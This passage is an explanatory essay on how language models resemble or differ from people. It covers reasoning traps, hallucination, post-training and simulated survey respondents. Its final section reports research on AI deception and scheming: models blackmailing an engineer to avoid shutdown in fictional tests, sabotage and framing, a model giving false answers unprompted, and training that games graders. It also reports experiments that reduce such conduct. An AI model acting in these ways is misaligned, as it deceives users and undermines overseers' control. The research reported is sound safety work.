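Chen and his colleagues suggested removing bad code from the training data, labelling code by quality, and using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct programs. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of reinforcement learning, so the 2021 gap is a poor guide to how today's coding agents behave. It still applies to the base models underneath those agents, which can be expected to continue bad code with more bad code for the same reason.

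### Reasoning traps

Psychologists have collected questions that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave such questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023). They used newly written versions so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people subtract $1 from $1.40 and say the camera costs 40 cents, but the right answer is 20 cents. The table shows some of the results on 150 puzzles of this kind.

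| | Correct | Trap answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The earliest models rarely gave the trap answer, because they couldn't interpret the puzzles well enough to arrive at it. GPT-1, for example, answered one puzzle with "a lot". Trap answers became common as the models grew larger, then nearly disappeared in ChatGPT.

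GPT-3-davinci-003, the most advanced of the older models, gave the trap answers more often than people did. This may be partly because the researchers set the temperature to zero, so a model that perfectly matched people would always make a mistake that 55% of people make on a puzzle. Hagendorff and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the older models answering without writing out any steps. When the researchers added a request to use algebra, trap answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because the model often got the algebra wrong.

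The older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, did much better when its prompt included solved examples. In one type of puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer is day 59, but day 30 is tempting. With seven examples, the model's accuracy on such puzzles rose from 12% to 92%. The examples may have taught it to subtract one from the total more than they revealed an understanding of doubling.

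Another 50 questions each contained a false assumption. One asked who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The researchers counted "Antoni Gaudí" as a trap answer only if the model correctly placed the church in Barcelona when asked separately. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the trap answer to 72% of these questions, and people did so for 64%. Asking the model to check for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18% to 54%. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly without this instruction.

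ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the puzzles when the researchers made it answer without writing out its reasoning, so written reasoning was not the main reason for ChatGPT's success. An earlier version of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), suggests that model size probably wasn't the reason either, because OpenAI had derived ChatGPT-3.5 from GPT-3-davinci-003. It suggests that more thorough training with human feedback and practice on similar puzzles are more likely explanations, but OpenAI had published too little about the training to confirm this.

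Later studies suggest that human-like errors have become less common but haven't disappeared. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a logic puzzle in which people tend to look only for evidence that confirms a rule, the models beat people in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. But they still showed signs of another human bias, the tendency to overestimate how common words are when they come to mind easily. Questions that test for this bias usually depend on the position of a letter in a word, and models read tokens rather than letters, so some of these errors may not come from imitating people.

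In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers on reasoning tests didn't resemble typical human errors. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5 made typically human errors most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

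Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that good prediction can produce false statements even when every statement in the training text is true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it makes with a given probability appear in real text at that rate on average. Training to minimise log loss pushes a model towards calibration.

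The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 true posts about lunches, and 500 of the lunches appear in only one post each. A method that Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate how often something new will turn up. By this estimate, about half of all future posts will describe lunches that are not in the training text. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half its probability to such lunches. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. As a result, about half of the posts the model writes will be false.

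In general, the theorem gives a lower limit:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. The proof also assumes that, given the training text, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. This assumption fails if, for example, someone eats the same sandwich every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly.

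A program that only repeated posts from its training text would never state a falsehood, but it would have an infinite log loss on new text, like the program that prints stored letters.

Birthdays show the same conflict between predicting text and telling the truth. If a model has no information about when someone was born, its best prediction is to give each of 365 days an equal probability. Its loss on the true date is then ln 365, or 5.9 nats, but a date sampled from those probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that gave 99% of its probability to "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates would rarely name a wrong date, but its loss on text that gives the true one would be 10.5 nats.

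The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. There is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. The theorem also implies little about facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala point out that these probably include most references to books and articles, so the references that chatbots notoriously invent need another explanation, such as the network's limited capacity. A developer can also avoid the theorem's limit by giving up calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

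### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They then asked why post-training hasn't solved the problem, even though it can easily teach a model to decline to answer.

The researchers argue that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Students guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores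 on such tests therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, giving one point for a correct answer and zero for declining, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, so it should answer. In general, the expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

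*Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to the website Live in the Future, it had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with 57% of answers correct. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one almost nine times out of ten. This fits with developers having rewarded accuracy more than caution, though one model isn't enough to establish that the scoring was the cause.

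Changing the reward seems to help. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

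### Copied and invented errors

Matching human text more closely has opposite effects on copied errors and invented ones. A model that matched the text perfectly would still repeat misconceptions as often as people write them. But if the text were accurate about birthdays, the same model would never invent one, because it would assign probability only to the true dates. No real model can match the text perfectly by learning from a sample in which many facts are missing. Removing falsehoods from the training text would therefore reduce copied errors but leave the invented ones that the theorem predicts.

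The two kinds of error also differ when someone repeats the question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, and when Kalai and his colleagues asked three chatbots about his dissertation, each invented a different title. Researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations. This check will often miss a misconception, because a model that has learned it from many writers tends to repeat it every time. Voting among several answers fails for the same reason.

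Imitation may still contribute to invented facts. Kalai and Vempala note that writers seldom begin to state a fact and then admit they don't know it. A model that imitates them will tend to finish the sentence, so it can copy their confident form while inventing the content.

### Getting the truth from a good predictor

A model that copies human errors may still be able to give the right answer. A good predictor has to continue both a medical textbook and a web page about miracle cures, so it benefits from learning what each kind of author believes. The better it can tell a mistaken author from a careful one, the easier it should be to get the careful author's answer, either by describing such an author in the prompt or by training the model further. On this view, these methods only have to select knowledge that the model gained through imitation.

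The early evidence from prompts was weaker than it seemed. With its weights unchanged, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the TruthfulQA questions after a prompt that encouraged truth, 20% after the standard prompt and 12.5% after one that encouraged falsehood. But the prompt that encouraged truth worked mainly by making the model non-committal. It raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by only about three percentage points over the standard prompt. Codex also gained little from an instruction to write correct code.

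Examples and further training worked much better. Codex wrote better programs after good examples, and GPT-3-davinci-003 avoided most of the traps in the bat puzzles after seeing a few solutions. ChatGPT avoided most traps without any examples. Kalai and his colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct, which suggests that models often have information about their mistakes that they don't express. The reply is therefore largely right about misconceptions that careful writers have corrected.

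It doesn't help with a birthday that the model never learned, where the best honest answer is "I don't know". It may also fail to correct mistakes that even experts make, because the training text contains no careful author with the right answer. Human raters who share a misconception might reward a model for repeating it. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning can correct errors that everybody makes. Elsewhere, a person has to recognise the right answer before training can reinforce it. Removing human errors is a drawback when a developer wants a model to imitate ordinary people, because simulated survey respondents can then give answers that are too well informed.

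## Assistants and simulated people: how further training changes the match

Post-training can raise capability a lot while the base model's loss stays the same, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. It also changes how a model writes and how it distributes probability, usually making it less like people. Researchers who want a model to stand in for survey respondents or experimental subjects can instead train it further to match people, and a model can fail at this by being too capable.

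### Grammar before and after instruction tuning

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart and colleagues gave six models about the first 500 words of a text, had them write the next 500, and compared each continuation with what the author had written. The main collection had 8,290 English texts of six kinds, from academic articles to film scripts. Two of the models were base versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were the same models after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, were also instruction-tuned.

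A program counted 66 features of grammar and style that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare kinds of writing. The table gives some of the rates as percentages of the human rate, so 100% is a perfect match.

| Feature | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("Checking her watch, she left") | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development") | 91% | 151% | 214% |
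| Paired words or phrases ("nouns and verbs") | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| "Because" | 105% | 38% | 20% |
| Passives with no agent ("the model was fitted") | 98% | 89% | 53% |
| Contractions | 129% | 139% | 60% |

The base model doesn't match human text perfectly, but on most of these features it is much closer than the tuned models, even though only the tuned models were asked to keep the style, tone and diction of the original. GPT-4o also used the words "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did. Reinhart and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the preferences of the people who rate answers during tuning, whether or not developers intended the effect.

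Classifiers that used only these counts could tell human text from a given model's about 93–98% of the time. A simpler classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature, did about as well on tuned models but was right only about 75% of the time on base models. The base models' differences from people therefore lie largely in how features combine. Model size made little difference, as most mistakes by a classifier that had to identify the writer as a person or one of the six models were between two sizes of the same model.

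### Detectors and imitated authors

Tuned models can write in other styles when given examples. In 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors on 495 passages that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote before ChatGPT existed. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. They also wrote a piece on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. All passages were about 500 words long.

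| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

When some of the most capable models of 2026 were given a plain prompt, a detector identified their text almost every time. With five examples in the prompt, 10% to 18% of passages got past the detector. The share was about a quarter for scientific passages but only 1% to 5% for fiction. Scientific prose may be easier to imitate because its conventions leave an author less room for a personal style.

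These rates depend on some of Epoch AI's choices. For example, it counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%. It also didn't test paraphrasing tools or manual editing. Even so, most imitations failed, so five examples bring a tuned model only part of the way back to human style.

### Replies on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tried harder to make models write like people. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated replies to tell the two apart. When the prompt included a description of the user, which is the usual method, the classifier was right at least 85% of the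 time for every model. Base models from three families were the hardest to detect.

Descriptions of the user did little to make the models' replies harder to detect. Adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning on real replies helped most with instruction-tuned models and made some base models easier to detect. With the best combination of methods, the classifier was still right about 75% to 85% of the time for most base models.

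The study concludes that larger models are no more human-like, which agrees with what Reinhart and colleagues found. But its evidence about size is weak, because eight of the nine models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters and the other had 70 billion.

Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the human said. They scored how closely each generated reply matched the meaning of the user's real one, with 1 being identical. On Reddit, the median fell from 0.25 with the usual method to 0.20 with the prompts that best evaded the classifier. They then had each model write 20 replies and selected one. Selecting for meaning raised the median to 0.36, while selecting for human style left it at 0.19.

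Style and meaning look close to independent in the second result, so "trade-off" seems too strong a word. Selecting by style and selecting by meaning gave the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. A trade-off would have made them agree less often than chance. A low score for meaning is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people's replies to the same post would be.

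Human judges may be easier to satisfy than classifiers. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people judge whole Reddit discussions and concluded that models can write realistic ones.

### Why rewards spoil the probabilities

Further training changes a model's probabilities, which style counts don't measure. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised log loss on human text, and GPT-4 was noticeably less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. A reward for correct answers can cause such changes, as an invented example shows.

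Suppose a base model faces many questions with two possible answers. It always gives its favourite a probability of 0.6, and the favourite is right 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Its log loss on the right answers is 0.673. If it samples its answers, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers makes the favourite more likely, because the favourite is right more often. Once its probability reaches 0.99, the model is right almost 60% of the time, but its log loss has risen to 1.848, because it is nearly certain of answers that are wrong about 40% of the time.

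As with 17 × 24, always taking the base model's most likely answer would have worked just as well as further training. Real post-training can teach new skills, but it also settles a choice that the base model left open.

Concentrating a model's answers on the most common one is mostly an improvement for an assistant but a serious fault in a simulated population. If 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that answers "support" 99 times in 100 has lost nearly all the disagreement.

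### Crowds that know too much

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposes a test for simulations of people called a Turing Experiment. It requires a model to reproduce the results of a study on a whole sample of people, rather than imitate one person as in Turing's game. The researchers created participants by varying the name in the prompt, for example "Ms. Olson", and letting the model complete the record of what that person did.

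In three of the four classic studies tried, the largest models came closest to the human results. The three were a game in which people accept or reject an offer of money, a test of confusing but grammatical sentences such as "The old man the boat", and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks.

The fourth study asked for estimates of obscure quantities. In a real crowd the guesses vary widely, although their average can be accurate. When newer models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 simulated the crowd, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy distortion, and they suspect it comes from the training that makes models more truthful, because earlier GPT models didn't seem to show it. That explanation is plausible,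 but the evidence is indirect, since the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too.

They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old called Alice who estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. Alice divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours, then converted this to 166 days. Both answers are right, but no ordinary five-year-old could have worked them out.

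### Simulating a thousand particular people

A name gives a model very little information about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) provided much more in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person, and the table shows how often it gave that person's answer on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

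| Source of the answer | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) quotes a ratio of 85% for earlier simulations that used interviews. The simulations here score 87% with interviews and 92% with interviews and surveys. But a program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about individuals, so the ratio makes any simulation look better than it is.

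This kind of accuracy also doesn't measure how well the simulation matches the group as a whole. When the simulation used only demographic facts, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of the real one, and the effects in the five experiments were typically 8.2 times too large. Interviews and surveys improved these figures to 87% and 4.9 times. A researcher who used the simulation to plan an experiment would still greatly overestimate the effect and recruit too few people.

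More information about the person didn't help predict choices in the economic games. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the sample's average for everyone (0.28). The simulated players' choices were closer than real players' choices to the ones that earn the most money, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. As with the exact melting points, the model gives a better answer than the person would.

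They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above Claude's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen had seen how other people answered the same questions and Claude hadn't. Still, training on other participants' data evidently made up for lower general ability. It didn't fix the predictions for the games, where the fine-tuned model became too generous instead of too rational and predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

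The European study suggests that such training stops helping when the questions are new. Its system, which can run on a laptop, was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 on the kinds of opinion survey it had trained on. For both systems, about 6% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the simulated and real results to agree. On new questions Claude did better, with 3.3% compared with 4.7% for the study's system.

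### Centaur

Centaur is the largest attempt to train a model to match people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on this text, minimising log loss only on the participants' choices.

On participants it hadn't seen, Centaur had a log loss of 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it 56% and the psychologists' models 57%. Centaur also beat Llama on a familiar experiment with a new story, on a gambling task with three options when similar tasks in its training had two, and on logic problems, which its training didn't include.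 Its scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady, and some improved. So further training can make a model more like people without making it less capable.

Critics soon questioned how much the log loss shows. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person over a whole session. For example, a person might choose the left of two slot machines 50 times, then switch to the right one for 50 more when the left stops paying. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines when playing by itself.

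Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on a task like this. In some runs it never adapted after the better machine changed. Llama predicted the choices less well but switched in a more natural way. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people. On a second task, which was in Centaur's training data, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved much like people on that task, with an average reward of 54.1 against 52.8 for people. Both results can be true, because players can earn similar totals with quite different timing.

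Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't understand the instructions.

The missing instructions are fair evidence of this, although the rest of the text often reveals what the task is. The misleading order to answer "J" is weaker evidence, because the transcript that follows shows a participant who often doesn't, and a good predictor should conclude that this person is ignoring the order. Centaur also predicted significantly worse in every altered version than in the original, so it made some use of what was missing. Liu and Ding say their result doesn't invalidate the general approach.

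Other critics found that Centaur performed too well to match people. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes complaints that it recalls far more digits than people do and has superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* also reports tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

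Another objection is one of principle and resembles Block's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would fit almost any regular data, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Both points count against calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter less for a stand-in, which only has to behave as people would in experiments nobody has run yet. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tested something close to this. AI agents developed theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with people. They concluded that such theories can generalise to humans.

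### Do users want a human tone?

People who use an assistant may not want it to sound like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured this with a score based on GPT-2's probabilities:

tone score = log [ (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text) ]

"Hello!" scores above zero because GPT-2 predicts that a person would say it. Computer code scores below zero. Texts that human annotators thought came from a person had significantly higher scores.

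Chatbots' answers had a less human tone than people's answers to the same questions, but a more human one than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues infer that post-training adds this tone. If so, post-training makes a model's tone more like people's but its grammar less like theirs. The inference is indirect, since web pages are rarely replies to anyone, and a base model might also sound more personal in a conversation.

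Across five collections in which people had compared answers, the preferred answers had a less human tone on average. The difference was small, at most about 4% in any collection. Greetings showed the opposite pattern, though that could be due to chance. Tone is hard to separate from quality in these data. One rejected answer to "how old are you?" was "i am 30 years old", which is false as well as human-sounding, and answers that open with pleasantries often contain less information.

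Cheng and colleagues ran a more direct test, which gave a weaker result. They trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-sounding one. The model's tone became less human, with no loss in overall benchmark performance. Annotators then compared it with the original on 500 prompts and preferred the new model's answer on 40% and the original's on 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some annotators found the original friendlier, while others disliked an AI apologising when it can't feel sorry. Many users apparently don't mind a human tone, but there is little sign that they miss it when it is reduced.

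### Close on one measure and far on another

Each of these measures compares a different part of a model's behaviour with people's, and each can miss a large difference elsewhere.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar counts and detectors | Style | Whether a person would say this at all |
| Spread of survey answers | Variety | Whether the right people give each answer |
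| Agreement with one person's answers | Knowledge of that person | Lost variety in the group |
| Estimates of obscure facts | Knowledge that people lack | Style and opinions |
| Log loss on choices | Patterns from one choice to the next | Behaviour when the model runs by itself |
| Tone score | Whether the text sounds spoken by someone | Whether it is true |

Further training changes how well a model matches people's grammar, errors, disagreement and choices separately, because each part of the training rewards something different. Raters who like polished prose change the model's grammar, and rewards for correct answers remove errors and disagreement. Centaur's training scored only choices, so it did not reward writing more like a person.

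The right measure therefore depends on the use. A program that plays a pupil for trainee teachers has to make a pupil's mistakes, and it hardly matters if a detector can recognise its prose. A ghostwriter's assistant, by contrast, should sound exactly like the author but get the facts right, even where the author would have got them wrong.

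## Deception: copied from people or learned from reward

People write things they know to be false as well as things they mistakenly believe. Fraudsters invent emergencies, employees make up excuses, and novelists write dialogue for characters who lie. A model that predicts this text well has to predict the lies too, so it gains some ability to deceive by matching human text closely. That doesn't mean it will deceive its users.

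### Ability and tendency

Suppose a collection of text contains many emails in which people tell a friend that their car's gearbox is failing, each followed by the advertisement they wrote to sell the car. One advertisement in ten says the car runs perfectly. To predict those advertisements well, a model has to track what the seller knows and the buyer doesn't, and which details would reveal the lie. Matching the text more closely therefore requires a greater ability to produce deceptive text.

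A model's tendency to deceive is how often it deceives in a given situation. If 10% of the advertisements in the collection are false, a model that matches the collection perfectly will write a false advertisement 10% of the time. That makes it less honest than an earlier version that did so 2% of the time, but more honest than one that did so 30% of the time. A closer match implies greater ability, but it only moves the tendency to deceive towards the human rate, which can be higher or lower than the model's earlier rate.

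Further training can reduce a model's tendency to deceive with little loss of capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best methods reduced each kind significantly and largely preserved general capability. A model trained this way can presumably still portray a liar convincingly in a novel.

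A model can also give false answers when it knows the true ones. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, it got 48.1% right, about the same as guessing, although its knowledge had not changed. Most people would approve of the apparent motive, but the user still gets a false answer instead of an open refusal. Unlike the models in the Turing test, Haiku gave false answers without being asked to deceive.

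### Two accounts of the tendency

On one account, an assistant is a character drawn from human text. A base model can write in almost anyone's voice, and post-training teaches it to write as a helpful assistant. In a situation unlike anything in post-training, the model does what its training text suggests an AI would do. That text includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that lie to avoid being switched off.

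On the other account, models learn deception from reward, whether or not anyone has written about such behaviour. If a false report of success scores as well as a true one and takes less work, training will tend to produce false reports. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) similarly attributes scheming to training that makes models trade off competing objectives. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

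Paul Christiano presented the second account to a general audience in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his and Geoffrey Hinton's argument that training from human ratings teaches a model to get high scores rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. The forecast is Christiano's judgement and goes far beyond what any experiment has shown, but experiments can test the claim about training.

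The two accounts make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| Change or situation | If the model plays a character from text | If reward shapes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents about AI, same rewards | Conduct changes | Little change |
| More training with flawed scoring | Little change, unless it suggests a different character | More misconduct |
| Different beliefs about what the grader wants | Little change | Conduct follows the beliefs |
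| No grader and no score to gain | Misconduct wherever it suits the character | Little misconduct |

### Changing what models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the main training text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

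The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two actions to choose from. The bad action always gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

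| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, even on questions that no document covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the model with extra bad examples showed no overall preference for bad actions. The improvement from removing documents about AI is better evidence of harm, because it suggests that what people ordinarily write about AI makes a model somewhat worse.

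Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, using example conversations and ranked pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, though it would have been the worst of the four if the models had simply copied their training text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a clear representation of it.

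The good examples worked nearly as well when they were added only in the last 1% of the training before post-training. Without the special prompt, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time with these late examples, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout that earlier training. Adding the examples reduced average scores on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

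These results support the first account for small models answering multiple-choice questions. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether good examples would outweigh a reward for behaving badly. In another test, good examples didn't stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow set of unsafe data.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic ran related experiments on much more capable models after finding that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes: safety training accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior spread from training on other tasks, or safety training didn't cover such situations and the model fell back on what it had learned in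 pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the gap between Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the test, which let the model act by using tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its good conduct were tied to the Claude character.

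They then tried several kinds of extra training. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three fictional tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
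| More dilemmas with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. These examples are the most informative case because they look much less like the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this revision the misconduct rate was 19%.

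In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

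These experiments show that text can change a model's conduct, but not that science fiction taught Claude 4 to blackmail people, since text could correct a problem that had another cause. The researchers also argue that reward wasn't to blame, because conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning. But they ran that test on tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training on coding or other work makes conduct worse. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded.

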